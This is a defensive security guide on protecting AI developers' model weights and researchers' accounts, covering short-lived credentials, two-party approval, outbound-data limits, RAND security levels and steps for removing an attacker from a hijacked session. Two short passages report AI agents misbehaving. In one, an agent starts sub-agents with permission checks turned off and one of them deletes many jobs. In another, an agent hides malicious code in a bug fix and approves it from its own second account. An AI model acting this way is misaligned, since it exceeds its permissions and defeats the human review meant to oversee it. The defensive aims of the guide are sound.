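Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy. The program proves to the cloud provider which machine or job it is running as, and the provider issues a credential that expires after, say, an hour. The program requests a new one before then. A credential copied to another computer works only until it expires, but a thief who controls the original machine can keep requesting new ones. Short-lived keys therefore work best on machines that do a single job and aren't also used for email.

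An stolen key can remain useful for weeks if nobody notices it. In a 2026 incident at Anthropic, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets programs use the company's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes.

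The contractors were not spies, and they did not reach model weights or customer data. The key's limited access probably did more to contain the damage than its eventual cancellation. The company responded quickly, within 90 minutes of being told, but it did not act until then. A key that expired every day would have forced the contractors to repeat the exploit daily, which might have exposed them sooner.

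### Separate accounts and temporary access

An engineer who administers a computing cluster should have two accounts, one for that work and another for mail, documents and ordinary research. The administrator account should have no mailbox, so that strangers cannot email it, and should work only on a managed device. Someone who steals a session from the everyday account can then read the engineer's mail but cannot control the cluster.

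The separation also limits what connected applications can do. The security blog ad-cloud-sec explains that when an app acts for a Microsoft user, it can do only what both the app's permissions and the user's own privileges allow. Suppose an AI assistant has permission to read every site in the organisation. If an analyst who can open a dozen sites connects it to her account, it can read only those, but with the same permission it might be able to read every site through an administrator's account.

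People also accumulate permissions as they move between projects, and someone who steals a session can use all of them, including those the owner never uses. According to Sonrai Security's *3 Prerequisites to Adopting Claude Platform on AWS*, roughly 92% of cloud identities with access to sensitive permissions have not used them. Sonrai sells tools for removing such permissions, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but anyone who has changed jobs within an organisation will recognise the problem.

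Temporary access avoids this accumulation. An engineer who needs to examine a training run requests access to that run for four hours, gives a reason, and loses the access automatically afterwards. Most of the time, a stolen session therefore exposes nothing sensitive. But a thief could also use the session to request access, so the system should require the engineer's passkey again before granting any request.

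A session can also reach further than its owner intends if the owner runs AI agents. Anthropic's August report, as ai.rud.is relates it, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed only because of the deletions, since its monitoring did not cover this employee's usage. No intruder was involved, but one in such a session could have used the agents to search the cluster, which would have left less visible damage than the deletions did.

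### Approval by a second person

Some actions, such as copying model weights out of storage or changing who can read them, are rare and serious enough to need two people. An engineer submits a request, a colleague checks it from a separate account and device, and the system acts only if the colleague approves. An attacker who has stolen one session can't complete these actions alone.

When Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, it listed two-party authorisation among the security measures for model weights, along with limits on outgoing data and control over which software can run on employees' computers. The stated aim was to protect weights against attackers who do not work for a state.

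A second-person approval check fails if one attacker controls both accounts. In a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an AI agent with its usual safeguards removed tried this on a real open-source project. According to ai.rud.is, the agent hid malicious code inside a legitimate bug fix and used a second account of its own to make the fix look approved. A company can make this harder by accepting approvals only from named employees who use hardware keys.

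A more common failure is that a colleague approves every request. A thief might write from the engineer's real account late on a Friday and say that a run will fail without access. The approver should call the engineer before approving an unexpected request. Requiring approval only rarely also helps, because someone who gets 30 requests a day will soon stop reading them.

### Limits on outgoing data

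Model weights are large, so if the computers holding them can send out only a small amount of data each hour, a thief needs days to remove a complete copy. An alarm triggered by an unusual total of outgoing data may go off before then.

OpenAI reportedly goes further to protect its weights. Babel's Ukrainian summary of a July 2025 Financial Times report describes a policy under which nothing connects to the internet without specific approval. The company also keeps much of its technology on isolated systems. Since 2024, it has restricted information inside the office too. Staff on the project that became the o1 model had to check that colleagues were also on the project before discussing it in shared spaces.

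Limits on how much data a session can download do not protect small secrets. A training method that took a company months to develop may fit in a two-page document, which a thief can photograph on a screen. Only restrictions on who can open such a document help protect it.

### One stolen session under two arrangements

In this invented example, an engineer signs in at 9:00 on Friday. At 18:00 malware copies her session, and the thief moves to another computer. The security team notices on Monday at 9:00 and ends the session.

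The researcher's mail and documents take up 20 gigabytes. The company's newest model has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, so its weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. The thief's one-gigabit-per-second connection carries 450 gigabytes an hour.

Under the permissive arrangement, a session lasts as long as somebody keeps using it, and one account gives access to everything the engineer has ever needed. Under the strict arrangement, a session lasts at most 12 hours, and the website renews a bound cookie every ten minutes. Access to the weights requires a separate account and a colleague's approval. The middle column shows the strict arrangement on a service that doesn't support binding.

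| | Permissive | Strict, without binding | Strict, with binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the stolen session works | 63 hours | 3 hours | Up to 10 minutes |
| Systems reached | Mail, documents, all source code, training data, weights | Mail, documents, one project's code | Mail, documents, one project's code |
| Mail and documents that could leave | All 20 gigabytes | All 20 gigabytes | Possibly all |
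| Weights that could leave | The full copy, in about 4.5 hours | None | None |
| Most the connection could carry | About 28,000 gigabytes | 1,350 gigabytes | 75 gigabytes |

Under the permissive arrangement, the attacker steals the weights before midnight on Friday, two and a half days before anyone notices. To stop the theft, the security team would have had to react within an evening.

In this example, the strict arrangement protects the weights completely but the mailbox much less. At full speed, the mailbox's 20 gigabytes would download in under three minutes. Mail services usually slow down bulk downloads, so the thief might not finish in ten minutes, but searching the mailbox for words such as "export" or "password" would take seconds. For a policy expert, preventing session theft is therefore more valuable than shortening sessions.

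If the thief also tricks a colleague into approving an hour of access to the weights, and the cluster can send out only ten gigabytes an hour, the thief can copy just 0.5% of the model in that time. A full copy would take 200 hours. An attacker who can run software beside the weights might first compress them to a quarter of their size, cutting the time to 50 hours but making the copy somewhat less accurate. Fifty hours is still long enough for an alarm to be useful, provided someone responds to it at the weekend.

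### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of protection for an AI developer's model weights. Each level corresponds to the most capable attacker it should usually stop. The report also roughly estimates how much each kind of attacker could spend on one operation.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
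|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

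The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold between SL2 and SL3, and again between SL4 and SL5, so a company that is one level short may face an attacker with a hundred times the budget it prepared for. The levels describe the kind of operation more than who the attacker is. SL3 covers a state group that sends out an ordinary phishing kit, but the same government could mount an SL5 operation if it wanted one company's weights badly enough.

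The scale covers the security of model weights, not policy experts' mailboxes. A company at SL5 could still lose its policy director's email through a relay if the mail system is outside the protected environment. The scale doesn't apply to a think tank, which has no weights. The methods documented for TA419 are also far cheaper than the attacks SL4 has to withstand.

### The Financial Times report of December 2026

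On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters said it could not independently verify the report, according to its story in Daily Sabah.

Reuters later reported Anthropic's reply that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems. RAND did not respond to requests for comment. OpenAI did not respond immediately either, but ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) includes a later statement from the company that calls model security one of its main priorities and says it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. The story is about exposure to theft, and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* ("Concern in the US") notes that it contains no evidence that Chinese hackers stole either company's models.

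Anthropic's objection is fair. Assessors who cannot inspect a system have to rely on documents, interviews and tests they can run from outside. They may miss a control that the company keeps secret, or credit one that does not work. "At or just below" level 3 is a more precise rating than this method can support.

The objection barely weakens the main conclusion, though, because Anthropic had already conceded it. In its August report, as ai.rud.is summarises it, Anthropic said that its ASL-3 protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer could currently withstand them. It listed ten controls for weights, including two-party approval, hardware keys and limits on outgoing data, but redacted caveats on six without identifying which.

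Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to the Free Press Journal (2026). She and Anthropic may disagree about whether the company has reached level 3, but neither claims that it has reached level 4.

*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges Anthropic's claim to meet its own narrower standard of being highly protected against most attackers. The policy text quoted in the post covers criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. It covers state programmes only when they use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", which under the policy means no novel attack chains.

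That wording fits the attacks in this field badly. When a state-linked group sends one engineer a carefully prepared message and a relay link, the attack is targeted but uses only well-known techniques. A company assessing whether its protections are adequate should treat such attacks as in scope, since they are cheaper and better documented than attacks through unknown software flaws.

### The dispute over cost

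Reaching a higher level would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. Rosen says these steps could slow the development of models. Researchers work by trying things quickly, and they may lose a day of work if they have to wait that long for access to a training run.

How much time a company loses to approvals depends on how many people need access. If 200 researchers each need two approvals a day, and each approval takes ten minutes of somebody's time, the total is about 67 hours a day, the work of eight full-time employees. If a reorganisation leaves only 20 people who need to touch the weights, the total falls to under seven hours, though the reorganisation itself may take most of the effort.

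Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. The company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision to postpone training. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* quotes him as ready to extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

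Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so the delay equals an eighth to a quarter of that gap. But part of the time was spent making models behave more reliably, which is unrelated to theft. The figure also covers only a single pause. It doesn't include the daily slowdown from stricter access, which no company has published a measurement of.

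The opposing argument is that theft does more harm than delay. A rival who copies the weights gains in one night what the developer spent billions of dollars to build, and can run the model without its safeguards. On that view, a delay of a few weeks is justified, but only if the security measures would stop a state. A company that spends six weeks moving from just below SL3 to just above it is still exposed to state attackers.

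Competition makes voluntary improvement difficult, because a company that tightens access alone loses time to rivals that don't. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who previously led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thinks AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", the Free Press Journal reports. A requirement would delay every American developer but not Chinese developers, so the size of the gap matters to this argument. Amodei has also called for legislation that would require security assessments before training begins and give regulators the power to block training.

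Rosen also wants government help, particularly access to classified threat assessments. After consulting more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AI Security Priorities* that no single company can handle state attackers. They propose public investment in protections that a company could not justify commercially. Their top priorities include hardware that protects weights while a model runs and tamper-resistant modules to store them.

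Several of these authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and governments, and they disclose that the company could profit from their recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The conflict of interest is a bigger concern for the argument for more audits than for the argument about classified intelligence, which only governments can supply.

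Gekker and colleagues also rank sharing threat intelligence and incident reports as the second-highest priority. Their proposal would connect AI developers, the wider industry and government. It does not include the think tanks and universities where many of TA419's targets work, although passing on a warning about one suspicious invitation would cost far less than building a restricted computing cluster.

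## Detecting a takeover and removing the attacker

A stolen session leaves traces in the identity provider's records even when it triggers no alert. Microsoft has published the most detailed descriptions of these traces, drawn from cases involving criminals or unnamed attackers, not spies. Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755* describes a group that diverted Canadian employees' salaries. The intrusions Microsoft described in September 2026 used the methods of extortion gangs. Microsoft does not name the attackers behind a relay campaign against energy companies that turned into business email fraud.

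A spy would use the same account features but might go unnoticed for much longer, because a spy who wants an export-control expert's mail only has to read it. A payroll thief has to write to HR and change a bank account, and somebody notices when the salary doesn't arrive.

### Signals in the logs

The provider gives each session an identifier and records the network address and the user agent, a line of text that names the browser or program making a request. In the Storm-2755 case, Microsoft logged an interruption in the victim's sign-in as error 50199. The user agent then changed to Axios, a tool that programmers use to send web requests, while the session identifier stayed the same. This is strong evidence that the session was stolen, because a person's browser wouldn't start identifying itself as Axios partway through a session.

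A rule based only on this change would have missed one of the September intrusions, because the attacker opened the victim's security information with the same session, Chrome user agent and browser identifier as the original sign-in. Microsoft also found that the attackers often used separate network addresses for signing in, exploring and downloading, so searching the logs for one address may uncover only part of an intrusion.

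| Signal | Innocent explanation | How much weight it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| Same session, different kind of program | Rare, though browser updates change version numbers | Strong |
| Same session, different network | Travel, a VPN or a phone hotspot | Weak alone |
| Unmanaged device, then visits to security settings | The owner is setting up a new laptop | Moderate until someone asks the owner |
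| New MFA method | A new phone | Strong if the owner did not add it |
| New application grant | A new calendar or note-taking app | Depends on what the application can read |
| New forwarding or deletion rule | Holiday cover or newsletter sorting | Strong if it sends mail outside or hides it |
| Unusual searches or downloads | A literature review or a new computer copying files | Weak alone, strong after another signal |

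How often a signal occurs innocently matters as much as how suspicious it looks. Suppose an institute has 200 staff, each of whom signs in from an unfamiliar place 25 times a year and adds a new MFA method every two years. That would produce 5,000 unusual sign-ins a year, too many to investigate, but only 100 new methods. If the two were unrelated, a new method would follow an unusual sign-in on the same account within an hour about once every three and a half years. In practice this would happen more often, because a new phone can cause both. The security team could still call everyone who adds a method, which would take about two calls a week.

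Unusual downloads are a less dependable signal because a patient attacker can copy data slowly. One of Microsoft's published searches flags 500 mailbox requests in an hour. Another flags 1,000 file events, or five gigabytes, in two hours through an anonymising proxy. An attacker who copied 40 messages an hour would stay far below these limits and still collect about 20,000 messages in three weeks.

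A quiet attacker is easier to find through changes that remain on the account, such as an extra authenticator app or a forwarding rule. A monthly review of the most exposed staff's accounts can find these even when the attacker isn't active. Regular activity at night can also reveal an attacker. Storm-2755 renewed stolen sessions at around 5 a.m. in the victim's time zone, when the owner was unlikely to sign in again and invalidate the attacker's access. Ordinary mail programs also connect overnight, so the user agent helps tell the two apart here too.

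Small organisations can start with the provider's built-in alerts. In its account of an April 2026 relay campaign that targeted more than 35,000 users, Microsoft lists alerts for an anomalous token, unfamiliar sign-in properties and impossible travel. An impossible travel alert flags two sign-ins too far apart for one person to have made the journey in the time between them. An attacker who connects from the victim's own area won't trigger it, and Microsoft has lower confidence in the alert for unfamiliar sign-in properties.

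### Why a new password is not enough

As with TA419's relay, a password reset alone does not reliably end an attacker's use of a stolen session. According to Microsoft's documentation, a reset can end access to Exchange, SharePoint and Teams within minutes. But the attacker may still have other ways to get in or receive mail.

| What the attacker has | After a password change | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
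| A session at a separate application | May continue | Signing the user out in that application |
| An added MFA method | Stays, ready for use with another stolen password | Deleting the method |
| A registered computer | Stays registered | Disabling the computer and revoking sessions |
| An application grant | Stays in force | Withdrawing the grant |
| An app-specific password | Still works in Microsoft 365 | Deleting the password |
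| A forwarding rule | Keeps sending mail out | Deleting the rule |

Mail rules can also hide the takeover from the account's owner. Storm-2755 moved messages containing "direct deposit" or "bank" into the conversation history folder, so victims did not see HR's replies. In the energy campaign, the attacker made a rule that deleted all incoming mail and marked it as read. A spy would have little reason to do anything so noticeable and would find it more useful to quietly copy selected messages, as UNC6508's rule did. An unexpected drop in incoming mail is still worth reporting.

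Waiting for the stolen session to expire is a poor plan. The tokens Storm-2755 stole stopped working after about 30 days if the group did not maintain its access, but it changed the passwords and MFA settings on a few accounts to stay in longer.

### The response, in order

After a device code attack, an organisation may think it has dealt with the problem by blocking device codes. The security blogger lydiagraslie, in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, points out that this prevents new tokens but doesn't cancel the ones an attacker already holds. Removing the attacker takes separate steps:

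1. **Save the evidence.** Export the sign-in and audit records, starting just before the suspicious activity. Take screenshots of the MFA methods, application grants and mail rules, because later steps delete them and may destroy the only record of the attacker's phone number or forwarding address. One person should do this while another starts step 2. Someone working alone should start with step 2, since revoking sessions doesn't erase the provider's logs.

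2. **Block sign-in and revoke every session.** *Revoke user access in an emergency in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) gives the clicks: clear "Account enabled" in the user's properties, save, then select "Revoke sessions" on the overview page. Do both, because an attacker who knows the password and has added an MFA method could otherwise sign straight back in. If it is impossible to disable the account, reset the password now.

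3. **Remove added sign-in methods and devices.** Read the list to the owner over the phone and delete anything they don't recognise. Do this before setting the final password, because an attacker whose phone number is on the account may be able to reset a "forgotten" password. Disable unfamiliar computers as well.

4. **Withdraw application grants and app-specific passwords.** Either could give the attacker access again once the account reopens. Check the account's administrative roles at the same time, and remove any that the owner should not have.

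5. **Delete forwarding and mail rules.** Blocking sign-in doesn't stop a mailbox from receiving and forwarding messages, so do this sooner if the screenshots show mail going to a strange address. Microsoft's guidance on compromised mailboxes has administrators check the mailbox's forwarding address separately from its inbox rules, and include hidden rules in the search. Organisation-wide rules need their own check.

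6. **Replace keys and passwords the account could read.** Search the mail and documents for them, as an attacker would. Replacing them earlier could let an attacker who is still connected read the new ones. A key that opens model weights or an administrator account is too dangerous to leave, so replace it immediately from a different account.

7. **Reset the password and check the device.** Give the owner the new password in person or by phone, never by email. They should first use it on a clean computer, because malware on the old one could steal the new session too. After an administrator enables the account again, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise it, and Exchange 35 to 40.

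### How long revocation takes

An attacker can keep some access for a time after an administrator clicks "Revoke sessions". CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, warns that access tokens cannot be revoked and work until they expire. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation partly solves this by having Entra notify participating services of the change, so that they reject the user's tokens before the tokens expire.

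| Where the attacker is using the access | Expected delay |
|---|---|
| Exchange, SharePoint or Teams, through a program that supports early refusal | Minutes, and up to 15 |
| A program or service without that support | Up to about an hour |
| A guest account | Up to about an hour |
| A document that several people are editing | Sometimes until someone closes the document or program |
| A separate application with its own session | Until that application ends the session |

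Research institutes often have many guest accounts, which give co-authors and visiting scholars from other organisations access to shared files. Microsoft's mechanism for refusing access tokens before they expire does not cover these accounts. Changes to conditional access rules can also take up to a day to reach the services, so a new rule is a poor way to remove an attacker who already has access.

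Separate applications are the least predictable part of removing an attacker. An application such as a project-management site may keep its own session open, which Entra cannot end directly. Microsoft recommends automated provisioning, which passes account changes to connected applications and typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes. For applications without it, the security team needs a list of those where it must sign the user out by hand. Google Workspace administrators can reset a user's sign-in cookies, and should test how quickly this works in the applications they use.

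### A report after ten minutes or a discovery after three weeks

In this invented example, an analyst with 20,000 messages in her mailbox signs in through a relay. The attacker starts collecting mail 11 minutes later, as in the September intrusion that Microsoft reconstructed, and copies 900 messages an hour. Her employer takes 15 minutes after her call to revoke the sessions, and Microsoft's services take another 15 to reject the stolen tokens. The employer keeps sign-in records for 30 days.

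| | Report after ten minutes | Discovery after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in blocked and sessions revoked | Minute 25 | Day 21 |
| Mail access ends | By minute 40 | Day 21, up to 15 minutes after revocation |
| Messages copied | Up to 435, about 2% | All 20,000, plus three weeks of new mail |
| Likely changes to the account | Perhaps a new MFA method | Possibly several ways back in |
| Keys to replace | All that the account could read | The same, plus any that those keys could open |
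| Sign-in records | Complete | Complete, with nine days left |

If the help desk had revoked the sessions as soon as she called, the attacker could have copied at most 210 messages, fewer than half as many. An attacker who searches first might still get the most important draft, so the remaining steps are necessary even after a quick report.

At 900 messages an hour, the attacker would copy the whole mailbox in just over 22 hours. Discovering the takeover on day 2 instead of day 21 would therefore save few of the old messages, but it would still protect nearly three weeks of new ones. If the employer kept sign-in records for only seven days, the team investigating on day 21 could no longer see the original sign-in and would have to assume that the attacker had read everything.

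### A shorter version for a personal account

A personal account has no administrator who can disable it, so its owner has to change the password near the start.

1. **Use a clean device.** Microsoft advises owners of compromised mailboxes to scan their devices for malware first. If another trusted phone or computer is available, use that and scan the suspect one later.

2. **Open the account's security page.** Change the password, then sign out of every session. The Finnish cyber security centre, NCSC-FI, recommends the same order for Microsoft 365, where the button is "Sign out everywhere" under "My profile". An employee can click it while waiting for the IT department.

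3. **Check the sign-in and recovery details.** Remove unfamiliar phone numbers, email addresses, passkeys, authenticator apps and devices.

4. **Check connected applications.** Remove any that are unfamiliar or no longer needed, and delete all app-specific passwords.

5. **Open the mail settings.** Look for forwarding addresses and filters that delete or move messages. In Gmail, also check whether anyone else has permission to use the mailbox.

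6. **Secure other accounts.** Look in the inbox and the deleted folder for password-reset messages, and change the passwords of any accounts they mention. Replace passwords or keys that someone could have found in old mail.

7. **Tell people.** Report the takeover to the provider, and to the employer if any work passed through the account. Call the contacts most likely to receive a message in the owner's name.

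An owner who can no longer sign in has to begin with the provider's account-recovery process. A friend or colleague can warn the owner's contacts in the meantime.

### Whom to warn and where to report

In the energy campaign, the attacker used one compromised account to send more than 600 phishing emails to contacts from recent email threads, both inside and outside the organisation. When recipients asked whether a message was genuine, the attacker replied from the same account, possibly to reassure them, and deleted the exchange. Warnings should therefore go by phone or from a different account, starting with the people in the most recent threads.

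The person the attacker impersonated also needs to know. They can warn their contacts and may already have heard from other recipients, as Lynne Parker had. Colleagues in the same field are likely next targets even if their names don't appear in the mailbox. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Proofpoint expects TA419 to keep impersonating real experts.

A useful warning gives the name and address the sender used, the subject of the request, the dates and what the recipient should check. It should not contain a working copy of the malicious link. Co-authors and officials also need to know if the attacker may have read their unpublished drafts or confidential comments, because they may have to change their plans.

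Reports to different places serve different purposes:

| Where to report | What it can achieve |
|---|---|
| The employer | Revoking access, examining logs and checking colleagues' accounts |
| The account provider | Recovering the account and looking for other victims |
| The service hosting the fake page | Taking the page down |
| National authorities | Connecting cases at different organisations and advising on a suspected state attack |

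The FBI and CISA accept such reports in the United States, as does the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain. The victim doesn't need to prove that a state was responsible. Under EU and UK data-protection law, an employer may also have only 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator. Waiting a week to be certain makes both kinds of reporting harder.

### Testing the arrangement

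A security team can run a timed drill to measure how quickly it can revoke access to a compromised account. The team creates a test account and signs in to mail, a shared document and several outside applications from two computers. An employee then reports the account as compromised through the usual channel, and the team records when a person answers, when an administrator revokes the sessions and when each service stops working. The team repeats the drill on a weekend. If mail stops after 12 minutes but the project-management site still works the next morning, the team adds that site to its list for manual sign-out.

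**Detection test.** SC Media's *Microsoft warns of cloud storage attacks, financial fraud scams targeting customers* quotes advice from Jon Baker of AttackIQ, a company that sells security testing. He suggests imitating the September intrusions by adding an MFA method after an unusual sign-in, using a program to explore the organisation's directory, and then downloading files with a script. The team can see which steps raise an alert. The team should also repeat the download slowly, since a spy has no reason to work as fast as the criminals did.

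When an organization repeats its count of accounts that accept a sign-in method a fake page can relay, it should report administrators and likely targets separately. The goal for both groups should be zero such accounts.

The security team can measure what share of simulated approaches staff report by sending them a harmless invitation, following it with a link if they answer, and counting how many report either message. If a real campaign reaches three people at an institute and each has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that the team hears from at least one is about 66% (1 − 0.7³). At 60% each, it is about 94%. The real chance may be lower because three colleagues with the same training may make the same mistake. The team should also record how quickly people report, and count separately those who clicked and then reported, because in a real attack their reports would prompt the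 team to revoke the attacker's access.
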